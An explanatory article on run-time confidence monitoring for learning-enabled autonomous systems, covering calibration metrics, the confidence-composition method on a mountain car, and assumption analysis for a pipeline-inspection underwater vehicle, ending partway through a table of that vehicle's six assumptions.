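# Run-time confidence monitoring of the assumptions behind safety guarantees for learning-enabled autonomous systems

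## What a safety proof assumes and what confidence in it means

Run-time confidence monitoring is a safety technique for autonomous vehicles and robots. Before the machine goes into service, engineers prove that it will stay out of danger. The proof holds only if stated assumptions are true about where the machine starts, how it responds to its controls, and how accurate its sensors are. An onboard program continually estimates the probability that those assumptions still hold. The technique matters most for machines that rely on neural networks, because nobody can fully check in advance how a network will behave in surroundings unlike its training data.

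A learning-enabled component is a part of a machine whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), a position paper, describes an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has three such components. An obstacle detector uses the forward sonar image to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. A perception network uses the side sonar image to estimate the vehicle's distance from the pipeline and its heading relative to it. A neural-network controller uses these numbers to issue steering commands.

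### What closed-loop verification proves

Closed-loop verification covers every starting point in a chosen set, whereas a test drive covers one run from one starting point. It treats the controller, the sensors and the physical vehicle as one system, in which each steering command moves the vehicle, which changes the next sensor reading and therefore the next command.

The usual method is reachability analysis. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes it for systems that move in discrete time steps. Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states, and let g(x) = f(x, π(x)) give the next state, where π is the controller and f the physics. For each time step in turn, the verifier computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from X₀. These sets are larger than the exact reachable sets, which can't be computed for nonlinear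 physics and neural networks. If none of the larger sets touches the unsafe region, no trajectory of the modelled system enters it within the time covered.

A failed proof does not mean that the system is unsafe, because the part of the set that touches the unsafe region may be only padding, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop*. Their tool was the strongest of the six they compared on a standard set of twelve problems. It certified six of the eight properties that were true, all for systems with at most six state variables. No tool certified the quadrotor, which has twelve.

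A camera or sonar image has vastly more dimensions than that, which is one reason the proofs need assumptions. For the underwater vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues found the perception network too complex to include in the verification model, so they assumed that its readings of distance and heading are accurate up to a fixed error. They also had to assume that the vehicle's response to a command stays within a fixed error of the model's prediction. The proof covers only the starting states from which verification succeeded; a vehicle that begins too close to an obstacle may have no safe move left. Each assumption can fail in ordinary ways. A strong current changes how the vehicle responds to its controls, and particles in the water degrade the sonar images. In both cases the vehicle may collide even though the proof is correct.

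*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) defines an assumption A as a set of triples, each containing a starting state, a dynamics model and a measurement model. A is *sufficient* for a safety property if verification succeeds for every triple in the set.

### If the assumptions hold, the system is safe

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the link between a proof and the real world as one implication:

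(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data and other material from the design stage, w is the real system, e is its environment, and u is all four together. In words, if the model satisfies the guarantee and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system also satisfies the guarantee.

The arrow runs one way. When A fails, the proof gives no information, and the system may still be safe. One cause is the padding in reachability analysis, which leaves some perfectly safe starting states outside the region that the tool could certify. Another is that an assumption can be irrelevant at the moment it fails. If the underwater vehicle has already detected the obstacle ahead, the assumption that its detector never misses an obstacle makes no difference just then. (Ruchkin and colleagues sort out such cases with what they call assumption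 effect analysis.)

A lower bound on safety follows in two lines. Split the probability of safety according to whether A holds:

P(safe) = P(safe | A) × P(A) + P(safe | not A) × P(not A)

Verification has established that P(safe | A) = 1, so

P(safe) = P(A) + P(safe | not A) × P(not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(safe) is at least P(A). An estimate of the probability that the assumptions hold is therefore also an estimate of a lower bound on the probability of safety. At run time, all these probabilities are conditional on what the sensors have recorded so far.

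Suppose P(A) = 0.8. In an experiment with a simulated car on a hill, Ruchkin and colleagues found that 18% of the runs that broke the assumptions stayed safe anyway. Taking that figure for P(safe | not A) gives

P(safe) = 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.836

In the underwater experiment, 6% of violations were harmless, so the probability of safety was 0.812, close to the lower bound of 0.8. If an assumption were so strict that 90% of violations were harmless, the probability of safety would be 0.98, but the bound would still be 0.8. A vehicle programmed to stop when the bound is below 0.9 would then stop unnecessarily. The bound would still be valid, but it is much more useful when the assumption is safety-relevant, meaning that violating it usually leads to a safety failure.

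The argument requires two things, neither of which holds automatically. The first is a complete list of assumptions. Suppose the proof also depends on an unstated assumption B, which holds only three-quarters of the time when A does. The guarantee then covers 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the cases, but a monitor that checks only A still outputs 0.8, and the true probability of safety can be lower than that.

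Such gaps look common. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Of the labels they attached to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions that accompanied safety guarantees than of those that accompanied feasibility or performance guarantees. Papers whose systems contained neural networks rarely stated any condition on the network itself. The papers are a selection from across venues, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but the unstated assumptions are largely those that a learning-enabled vehicle depends on most.

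Second, the estimate of P(A) must be calibrated. If the assumption holds in only 60% of the cases where a monitor outputs 0.8, the lower bound on the probability of safety in those cases is 0.6, not 0.8.

### Confidence and calibration

In this literature, confidence is an estimate of the probability that an assumption holds, given the observations so far. A confidence monitor is a program that computes this estimate, a number M between 0 and 1, from the sequence of sensor readings. The monitor has to estimate because many assumptions concern quantities that the vehicle cannot observe. For example, the vehicle cannot check that the detector's distance to an obstacle is within a metre of the true distance, because it has only the detector's output.

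A monitor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often the assumption holds. For example, the assumption holds in about 80% of the moments when a calibrated monitor outputs 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues measure departures from calibration in three ways. For each confidence level p, P(A | M = p) is the frequency with which the assumption holds when the monitor outputs p.

- Expected calibration error: ECE = the average of |P(A | M = p) − p| over all the monitor's outputs
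- Maximum calibration error: MCE = the maximum over p of |P(A | M = p) − p|
- Conservative calibration error: CCE = the maximum over p of (p − P(A | M = p))

ECE and MCE were in wide use before 2021. CCE was new, and it drops the absolute value to distinguish underconfidence, which causes false alarms and wastes time, from overconfidence, which lets real danger go undetected. If CCE is zero or less, the monitor is not overconfident at any confidence level, and Ruchkin and colleagues call it conservative.

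With real data one cannot condition on an exact value of p, because few moments share it. The remedy is to sort the outputs into bins. For bin k, let n(k) be the number of moments in it, conf(k) their average confidence and occ(k) the share of them in which the assumption held. With N moments in all, the estimates are

ECE ≈ Σ (n(k) / N) × |occ(k) − conf(k)|

MCE ≈ max |occ(k) − conf(k)|

CCE ≈ max (conf(k) − occ(k))

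Here is an invented example with 1,000 moments and five bins:

| Confidence bin | Moments | Average confidence | Share in which the assumption held | Confidence minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.02 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.84 | +0.08 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.069. The MCE is 0.15 and comes from the second bin, where the monitor's confidence is too low. The CCE is 0.08 and comes from the top bin, where its confidence is too high. The top bin is more worrying for safety, although its gap is about half as large, because the vehicle carries on as normal when confidence falls in that bin.

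CCE also fits the lower-bound argument. Because A guarantees safety, P(safe | M = p) is at least P(A | M = p) at every level p. A monitor that overstates the probability of the assumption by at most 0.08 therefore overstates the probability of safety by at most 0.08. Ruchkin and colleagues prove this theorem, which requires only that the assumption be sufficient for safety. Subtracting 0.08 from each reading of the monitor in the table therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, as long as the vehicle keeps operating in the conditions that produced the table.

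Calibration alone is a poor test of a monitor, because a useless monitor can pass it. In the table, the assumption held at 593 of the 1,000 moments. A program that ignores every sensor and always outputs 0.593 has an ECE, an MCE and a CCE of exactly zero, yet its output is the same in clear water as on a collision course with a rock. For this reason, Ruchkin and colleagues report two further measures alongside the calibration errors.

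The first is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold moves from 0 to 1. It equals the chance that a random moment when the assumption held gets a higher confidence than a random moment when it did not, with ties counting half. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC depends only on how the moments are ranked, so a monitor can have an excellent AUC even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

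The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence mᵢ and the outcome aᵢ, (1/N) Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is 1 if the assumption held at moment i and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it penalizes justified uncertainty. A confidence of 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25, even when 0.5 is the correct probability.

On the invented data, the constant program has an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.241. If we assign each moment its bin's average confidence, the monitor in the table has an AUC of about 0.79 and a Brier score of about 0.181. The monitor is clearly the better one to install, even though it is worse on all three calibration errors.

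### Alarms, outlier detectors and yes-or-no checks

Engineers had watched autonomous systems at run time long before anyone proposed confidence monitors, and three older techniques are easy to confuse with them.

Threshold alarms work on state variables. A collision warning sounds when an obstacle is too close for the speed of approach, with a margin that the designer fixed in advance. The margin is the same whether the sonar image is sharp or murky. More advanced versions predict the vehicle's motion some seconds ahead, but Ruchkin and colleagues object in their position paper that the prediction relies on the same models of dynamics and perception that are in doubt. Confidence monitoring still needs a threshold, because someone has to decide at what confidence the vehicle hands over to a backup controller, and the handover must happen early enough to help. However, this threshold applies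 to a probability that already reflects how good the sensor data are.

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data, but it does not determine whether those inputs make the system unsafe. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of an odd-looking image of a stop sign. It is unclear how far such an image undermines a proof that the car will not collide, since the network may well have read the sign correctly. A detector can also miss a violated assumption, as when a strong current breaks the dynamics assumption while every sonar image looks ordinary. Its score can still be a useful input to a confidence monitor once it is calibrated against a particular assumption.

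Yes-or-no checks are the methods most similar to confidence monitoring, because they test assumptions. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer presented in 2014, derives monitors from a verified model of a physical system. The monitors check whether the behaviour observed so far fits the model. Later work extended such checks to systems with variables the monitor cannot observe.

In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta use a water heater to show how much a model can add to a monitor. The temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on and falls by 10 to 20 while it is off. Once the heater is on, only a permanent fault can switch it off. The monitor can observe the temperature and the switch but not the fault. After a switch-on command and temperatures of 0, 20 and 10, it can conclude that the water will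 never reach 100, because the drop shows that the fault has occurred. A monitor without the model could never conclude this, because it could not rule out a later reading of 100.

The method has four verdicts. Three are about the property, which is true given the model, false given the model, or still undecided. The fourth, "out-of-model", means that no behaviour of the model could have produced the observations. A jump from 0 to 50 degrees in one step would be out-of-model, and so would a reading of 20.1 if the model does not allow for thermometer error. A broken assumption and a slightly noisy sensor then get the same verdict, and a graded number helps tell them apart.

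Safety contracts apply a yes-or-no test to hardware over a longer period. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, often relies on component failure rates from a handbook. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate the highest rate of dangerous failures each critical component can have without the whole system missing its safety target. They write that maximum into a contract and compare it with the rate observed in service. In their example of automated guided vehicles in a factory, the handbook rate for the control system is 4 × 10⁻¹³ and the contract allows up to 3.41 × 10⁻¹², about eight and a half times as much. If the observed rate exceeds the maximum, the contract is broken and the engineers must revisit the safety argument. Because the test uses a component's record in service, it cannot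 show whether a particular vehicle is in trouble at a given moment.

One clear advantage of yes-or-no checks is that engineers can prove the monitor itself correct when it comes from a formal model, as Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge. A confidence monitor has no such proof, only a record of calibration on past data. But it covers assumptions that no formal model captures well, above all those about what a perception network outputs for a given image.

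### Where the idea came from

By 2021 the parts of run-time confidence monitoring existed in separate fields. Formal verification had assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's guarantee rests on explicit assumptions about the others. Oleg Sokolsky, Insup Lee and two co-authors had described monitors for such assumptions in 2016. Statistics had a theory of calibrated forecasts. Safety-case researchers had tried several ways of attaching a changing degree of confidence to a safety argument, including Bayesian networks, as *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) recounts. From 2019, a tool called Verisig could verify closed-loop systems with neural-network controllers, which created a new kind of guarantee to worry about.

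Ruchkin, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and Lee joined these parts in their position paper by proposing to monitor each assumption of a proof separately and combine the results into one confidence in the guarantee. All four were then at the University of Pennsylvania, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded the work through its Assured Autonomy programme. The position paper reported no results because the underwater case study was still under way. It also noted that the lower bound could be so cautious in practice that it would set off false alarms. The confidence-composition paper of the same year turned the proposal into a three-step method with definitions and experiments.

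## A mountain car: two assumptions, two monitors, one confidence

Ruchkin and colleagues call their three-step method confidence composition, or CoCo. Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down the logical formula that links those assumptions to safety. Next, they build and calibrate a monitor for each assumption. Finally, they choose a function that combines the monitors' outputs into one number. The mountain car, a standard toy problem in reinforcement learning, is the simpler of the two test systems. Each of its equations fits on one line, so readers can follow a confidence from the proof to the result.

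### The car and its controller

An underpowered car stands in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill in front of it. The engine is too weak to pull it straight up, so the controller must first back the car up the opposite slope and use the descent to gain speed. Two numbers describe the car's state, its position p and its velocity v, both horizontal. From step k to step k+1 they change as follows:

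p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.0015 u(k) − z cos(3p(k))

The throttle u lies between −1 and 1, and z is the steepness of the hill. The bottom of the valley is at about p = −0.52. The slope is steepest at p = 0, where gravity reduces the velocity by z per step and the engine adds at most 0.0015. In each simulated run, z is either 0.0025 or 0.0035 with equal probability, so gravity is stronger than the engine at p = 0 at either steepness.

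The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. A run counts as safe if the car reaches position 0.45, just short of the summit, within 110 steps. Safety can mean arriving on time here, rather than avoiding a collision, because CoCo's definition of safety covers any yes-or-no property of a whole trajectory.

The controller receives only distorted measurements of position and velocity:

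measured p = p + c v

measured v = v + d p

The noise parameters c and d stay fixed during a run. The error in the position reading depends on c, which lies between −1 and 1, and grows with the car's speed. The error in the velocity reading depends on d, which lies between −0.01 and 0.02, and on the car's position. With d = 0.02, a car at rest at p = −0.5 appears to be rolling backwards at 0.01 per step, more than six times the speed that full throttle adds in one step.

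The controller is a neural network that earlier researchers had trained for this task and verified with Verisig. Ruchkin and colleagues extended the verification to cover the distorted measurements.

### From the proof to two assumptions

The controller does not succeed for every combination of starting position and distortion, so the engineers use a grid search to find where the proof works. They divide the possible values of p₀ (the starting position), c and d into small boxes, and may simulate some runs to discard the boxes in which the car clearly fails. They then run the verifier on each remaining box. The boxes that pass make up the verified region.

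This gives the two assumptions:

- A₁: the starting position and the noise parameters c and d lie in the verified region.
- A₂: the car follows the dynamics equations with z = 0.0025, the less steep hill, and with c and d inside their stated ranges, up to a fixed error.

The paper prints the steepness in A₂ as 0.025. This is evidently a misprint, since the simulations use only 0.0025 and 0.0035.

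The car can be late if either assumption fails, so the guarantee needs both, and the formula is A₁ ∧ A₂ ("A₁ and A₂"). A system that needs only one of its two redundant sensors would use "or" instead. The parts must together imply the full assumption behind the proof. The probability that all the parts hold then can't exceed the probability that the full assumption holds, so any error in the split makes the confidence too low rather than too high.

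Ruchkin and colleagues monitor A₁ and A₂ separately, though a single monitor is possible in principle, because the two call for different techniques and a suitable one already exists for each. They also had to choose how much behaviour the model should cover, since a broader model is more useful but harder to verify. A proof that allowed no measurement noise would be easy to obtain, but its monitor would raise an alarm on almost every real run. They started with small models that the verifier could handle and widened them step by step.

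### Monitoring the start with weighted samples

A₁ concerns three numbers, p₀, c and d, which are fixed from the start of a run. Whether A₁ is true therefore doesn't change during the run, although evidence about it accumulates.

The start monitor, M₁, begins with a large random sample of triples (p₀, c, d), each a possible set of true values. For each triple, it uses the dynamics equations to predict the current sensor readings. Triples whose predictions closely match the actual readings gain weight, and the others lose weight. M₁ outputs the share of the total weight on triples inside the verified region.

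Here is an invented example with only four triples. Each starts with a weight of 0.25, and two of them lie in the verified region, so M₁ is 0.5. Suppose the next reading has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 under the two triples inside the region, and 0.2 under each of the two outside. Multiplying the weights by the likelihoods and rescaling the products to add to 1 gives new weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so M₁ rises to 0.75.

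The mountain car makes this task unusually easy. Because the car starts at rest, its first position reading equals p₀ exactly, and its first velocity reading equals d times p₀. The first pair of readings therefore reveals p₀ and d, two of the three unknowns, and later readings begin to reveal c as soon as the car moves. As expected, M₁ performs very well when measured against A₁, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.021 and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.987.

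### Monitoring the dynamics with ModelGuard

The dynamics monitor, M₂, examines the last six observations with a consistency test that Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues introduced in *ModelGuard* (2021). The test looks for some setting of the unknown quantities under which the model would have produced these observations, to within an error ε. Let x be the unknown quantities, u the control inputs, y the observations and G(x, u) the model's output. The observations are consistent with the model if

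min over x of ‖G(x, u) − y‖ ≤ ε

where the distance ‖·‖ is the largest error in any single reading.

Finding the exact minimum is hard when G is a neural network, so ModelGuard tries random values of x. Once one reproduces the observations to within ε, the observations are certainly consistent and the search ends.

If no sample fits the observations, ModelGuard uses the failed samples to rule out the values of x around them. This method requires the model's Lipschitz constant L. Moving x by some distance changes no output by more than L times that distance. So if a sample misses the observations by D, which is more than ε, no value of x closer to the sample than (D − ε)/L can fit either.

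Carpenter and colleagues tested the tool on their own mountain car model. Its unknowns were a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, with L = 3.47 and ε = 0.005. A sample that misses by 0.075 rules out every point within (0.075 − 0.005)/3.47 = 0.020 of it in both dimensions, a square covering about 0.65% of the space.

The neighbourhoods overlap, so their areas can't simply be added, and calculating the exact total would mean comparing every pair. ModelGuard uses a probabilistic bound instead. A point remains possible only if none of the K samples lands near enough to eliminate it. If the zone in which a sample would do so covers a share R of the space, the chance that all K samples miss it is (1 − R)^K. The zone that the method can guarantee is half as wide in each dimension as the neighbourhood itself, so R is about 0.0016 in the example. After 1,000 samples,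 about 20% of such points remain possible, and after 3,000 fewer than 1% do. The tool averages this quantity over its samples and adds an allowance for sampling error. It then outputs a share γ of the space that it has ruled out, with a probability of at most δ that γ is too high. (With the constants as printed, the formula for γ divides by zero. The proof goes through if the allowance is slightly larger.)

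Carpenter and colleagues ran the tool on 40 simulated recordings of the car and added random noise to half of them. It labelled 20 recordings consistent, and γ rose above 0.9 for the others. A consistent label took less than half a second, but a confident "inconsistent" result took too long for use on a moving vehicle. They suggest treating observations as probably inconsistent if the tool doesn't find a match quickly. They applied this to four recorded drives of a model racing car, two of which ended in a wall. An alarm that required more than two-thirds of a one-second window to be inconsistent would have sounded three seconds before a crash. Four drives are a small sample, but the example shows how such a test could help before γ is high.

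A match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that some setting of the unknowns fits. In another test, 18 of 36 recordings of a simulated underwater vehicle were made with a damaged fin. ModelGuard labelled 21 of the 36 consistent, so at least three recordings with the damaged fin fitted the model. The mountain car has the same problem. The two hills differ by 0.001 × cos(3p) in each velocity update, which is at most 0.00036 where the car starts. Six observations from that area may well fit the wrong hill, because the model can adjust the car's state and the noise.

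M₂ is 1 if ModelGuard finds a match. Otherwise, Ruchkin and colleagues define M₂ as the share of the parameter space that ModelGuard has ruled out. This looks like a slip, because ruling out a larger share is stronger evidence against A₂. The confidence in A₂ should presumably be one minus that share.

M₂ is much weaker than the other monitor. Against A₂, it has an ECE of 0.157, an AUC of 0.764 and a Brier score of 0.225. That Brier score is not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Ruchkin and colleagues note that M₂ tends to output extreme values, which makes it hard to calibrate.

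### Platt scaling and the price of overconfidence

All these figures are for monitors after calibration. The method is Platt scaling, which adjusts a monitor's output m without any knowledge of how the monitor works. It first converts m to log-odds, LO(m) = log(m / (1 − m)), and then calculates

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(α LO(m) + β))

With α = −1 and β = 0, the monitor's output doesn't change. With α = −0.5 and β = 0, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and an output of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which suits a monitor whose raw outputs are too extreme. A positive β lowers every output. An output of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the software has to cap it first.

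The engineers fit α and β to past data in which they know whether the assumption held at each moment j (aⱼ = 1) or not (aⱼ = 0). They choose the values that minimize

−Σ [(1 − λ) aⱼ log(m′ⱼ) + λ (1 − aⱼ) log(1 − m′ⱼ)]

The first term penalizes low confidence when the assumption held, and the second penalizes high confidence when it did not. Standard Platt scaling has λ = 0.5, which weights both errors equally. With λ = 0.8, overconfidence counts four times as much as underconfidence.

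A short calculation shows what this ought to do. Take a group of moments with the same raw output, and let q be the share of them in which the assumption held. The loss for this group is smallest when

m′ / (1 − m′) = ((1 − λ)/λ) × q / (1 − q)

For λ = 0.5, m′ equals q, and the monitor is calibrated. For λ = 0.8, the monitor's odds are a quarter of the true odds, so a true frequency of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a true frequency of 0.5 gives 0.2. The monitor is then deliberately miscalibrated in the cautious direction. However, the calculation assumes that the curve can pass through the ideal point for every group at once, which a curve with only two adjustable numbers generally can't do.

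### Five ways to combine two confidences

Suppose that after calibration M₁ is 0.9 and M₂ is 0.7. Ruchkin and colleagues propose five functions for combining two such values into a confidence in A₁ ∧ A₂.

| Function | Formula for two monitors | Result for 0.9 and 0.7 | Needs joint data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | M₁M₂ | 0.63 | No |
| Power product | (M₁M₂)² | 0.40 | No |
| Weighted average | w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ | 0.74 with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | No |
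| Logistic regression | 1 / (1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁M₁ − w₂M₂)) | Depends on the fitted weights | Yes |
| Sequential Bayes | Previous confidence × P(M₁, M₂ given A₁ ∧ A₂) / P(M₁, M₂) | Depends on past records | Yes |

Joint data are records in which both monitors ran at the same time and the engineers know whether both assumptions held. If a function doesn't need joint data, separate teams can develop and calibrate the monitors using their own datasets.

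The product is the correct probability that both assumptions hold if they are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. The power product is deliberately cautious. It raises each of n confidences to the power n before multiplying them, so for two monitors it is the square of the product. If 0.9 and 0.7 are the true probabilities, the probability that both assumptions hold must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, so the power product of 0.40 is too low.

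The weighted average comes from a different problem, merging several estimates of the same quantity. Each monitor's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its output. Variances of 0.16 for M₁ and 0.04 for M₂ would give the weights in the table. An average always lies between the two confidences, but the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed the smaller one. If M₁ is 0 and M₂ is 1, the car has certainly started outside the verified region, but an average with equal weights is still 0.5.

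Logistic regression treats the two confidences as plain numbers rather than probabilities and fits weights that best predict whether both assumptions held, using the same λ-weighted loss as the calibration.

Sequential Bayes starts at 0.5 and updates its value at every step. Its histograms record how often each pair of outputs occurs overall and how often it occurs when both assumptions hold. Suppose that pairs near (0.9, 0.7) make up 4% of all moments, but 6% of those when both assumptions hold. The ratio is 1.5, so the confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the same pair occurs again at the next step, the formula gives 1.125, which is not a probability. The published formula has no step that prevents this. It treats each new pair as fresh evidence, but consecutive windows of six observations share five, so it counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

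### How well the combinations predict safety

The experiment had 2,002 runs with 196,449 samples in all, about 98 per run. The simulator varied the start, the noise parameters and the hill, and added small random disturbances so that the car never matched the model exactly. Ruchkin and colleagues tuned the monitors and combinations on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. With λ = 0.5, the results for predicting whether the car would arrive in time were as follows, where CCE is the conservative calibration error:

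| Confidence | ECE | CCE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.313 | 0.699 |
| M₂ alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.307 | 0.674 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.202 | 0.784 |
| Power product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.234 | 0.784 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.244 | 0.742 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.212 | 0.764 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.331 | 0.760 |

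M₁ predicts almost perfectly whether A₁ holds, but it is mediocre at predicting safety. A car can start well inside the verified region and still arrive late because the hill is too steep, which A₁ does not cover. Multiplying M₁ by the much weaker M₂ cuts the ECE by more than half and raises the AUC from 0.699 to 0.784.

The product is still far from a reliable probability. At its worst level, it overstates the chance of arriving in time by 18 percentage points. It predicts whether the two assumptions hold better than it predicts safety, with an ECE of 0.087 and an AUC of 0.887. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a car that breaks the assumptions can still arrive in time.

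The power product has the same AUC as the product, since squaring doesn't change the order of the outputs. Its ECE is much higher, and its CCE is barely better. The weighted average overstates safety by up to 47 points, as expected, since it can exceed the smaller confidence.

Sequential Bayes separates safe from unsafe runs better than either monitor alone, but it is worse calibrated than both. A likely reason is that it counts evidence repeatedly. It is a clear exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that combined monitors are better calibrated than their constituents. Joint data also brought no general advantage on this system. Logistic regression matches the product's ECE and is far less overconfident, but the product and its square tie for the highest AUC.

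The comparison also slightly favors the combinations, because M₁ and M₂ were never meant to predict safety on their own, and the experiment includes no monitor that learns to predict late arrival directly from the sensor readings. The experiment shows that two monitors are better than one on this task, but it doesn't test whether monitoring assumptions predicts failure better than a direct approach.

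### Whole runs or single samples

Ruchkin and colleagues say they split the data randomly into tuning and test halves, but not whether they divided it by run or by sample. The 98 or so samples from one run share the same start, noise, hill and outcome. If a run's samples fell in both halves, the test would partly repeat the tuning data and the results would look too good. The risk is small for Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, and larger for the histograms of sequential Bayes.

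The published standard deviations suggest that each run was kept whole when the data were split. Platt scaling preserves the order of a monitor's outputs, so the AUC of M₁ can vary between repetitions only because the test halves differ. The standard deviation of its AUC for predicting safety was 0.01. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives about 0.01 for random halves of 2,002 runs, if each run counts as one observation, and about 0.001 for random halves of 196,449 independent samples. This evidence is not conclusive, because the AUC of M₂ against its own assumption varied by only 0.002. However the data were split, all the test runs came from the same simulator, with the same two hills and the same ranges of noise.

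### Why extra caution failed at the top

Ruchkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with λ = 0.8 to make the confidences conservative. This worked for M₁, whose CCE against A₁ fell from 0.152 to −0.002. But the product's CCE for predicting safety barely moved, from 0.180 to 0.176, while its ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.223. The product became too conservative at other levels and stayed overconfident where it had been before.

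They traced the problem to M₂. Its outputs became more conservative on average, but those of 0.9 and above became less conservative. A product can reach 0.9 only if both factors are at least 0.9, so its highest values depend on those outputs of M₂, and one bad bin out of ten is enough to keep the CCE high.

The weighted loss doesn't prevent this, because it is a sum over all moments, and a curve with two parameters can reduce that sum by falling in the middle of the range while rising at the top. Every match that ModelGuard finds also has the same raw output, 1, so Platt scaling must give all matches the same confidence, including those in which six observations from the steep hill happened to fit the gentle hill.

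Squaring the product did not help either, because the square of a number close to 1 is also close to 1 (0.97 squared is 0.94). The power product's overconfidence was in the bin from 0.9 to 1, and its CCE for safety was still 0.169 with λ = 0.8.

Logistic regression did become conservative, with a CCE of −0.237, but its ECE more than doubled to 0.276, and the method needs joint data. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that the field needs calibration methods that guarantee conservatism, and they suggest using a combined confidence as an early warning rather than as the final assessment of safety.

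## An underwater vehicle: finding the assumptions that matter

The mountain car needed both of its assumptions to hold at every moment, so Ruchkin and colleagues joined them with a plain "and". Their second test system, a pipeline-inspection vehicle, is more complex. It has more assumptions, and some of them matter only part of the time. The vehicle comes from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which aimed to provide continual assurance of learning-enabled systems, at design time and in operation (DARPA, 2020). The programme set challenge problems in the air, on land and under water.

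### The mission and the proof

The vehicle follows a pipeline along the seafloor and inspects it for cracks. When the water ahead is clear, it should keep a constant distance from the pipeline, chosen to give the sharpest sonar image. When an obstacle appears, it must keep a set distance from the obstacle without losing the pipeline. It can fail by hitting something or by losing track of the pipeline.

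The proof includes only one of the vehicle's three learned components, the neural-network controller, as an actual network. It uses assumptions in place of the other two, the obstacle detector and the perception network.

The proof uses Verisig. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, started from existing tools for hybrid systems, which follow differential equations within a mode and jump from one mode to another. Such tools could handle a vehicle's physics but not a neural network, so Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system too. The trick works for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a common function for computing a neuron's output y from its input x. Let y(t) = σ(xt). Then

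dy/dt = x y (1 − y), with y(0) = 1/2

At t = 1, y equals σ(x), so following this equation for one unit of artificial time gives the neuron's output. Each layer of the network becomes a mode. After the last layer, the system jumps to the vehicle's motion, which it follows until the next command is due. A reachability tool can then analyse the controller and the vehicle together.

The method is hard to apply when the controller has many inputs. *Case Study* (2019) tested Verisig on a small racing car that steers by laser range-finder, and the largest set-up the tool could handle had about 40 laser rays. The network took only about 10% of the verification time. The rest of the system was much harder to verify, especially the model of what the sensor measures from each position. A sonar image contains far more than 40 values, and no simple equation describes how the seafloor produces it.

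### Six assumptions and one formula

Ruchkin and colleagues use assumption effect analysis to find out when each assumption matters. It follows the pattern of hazard analysis, in which engineers trace how each component's possible failures affect safety. For each assumption of the proof, the engineers ask what the vehicle would do if the assumption were false, and in which operating mode that could cause a safety failure. They then write the answers as a logical formula.

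The position paper lists six assumptions for the vehicle:

| Assumption | Needed with no obstacle reported | Needed with an obstacle reported |
|---|---|---|
| A₁: the current state is one from which verification succeeded | Yes | Yes |
| A₂: the vehicle moves as the dynamics model predicts | Yes | Yes |
| A₃: the error in the distance to the obstacle is within a bound | No | Yes |
| A₄: the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are within bounds | Yes | Yes |
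| A₅: the detector misses no obstacle | Yes | No |
| A₆: the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there | No | Yes |

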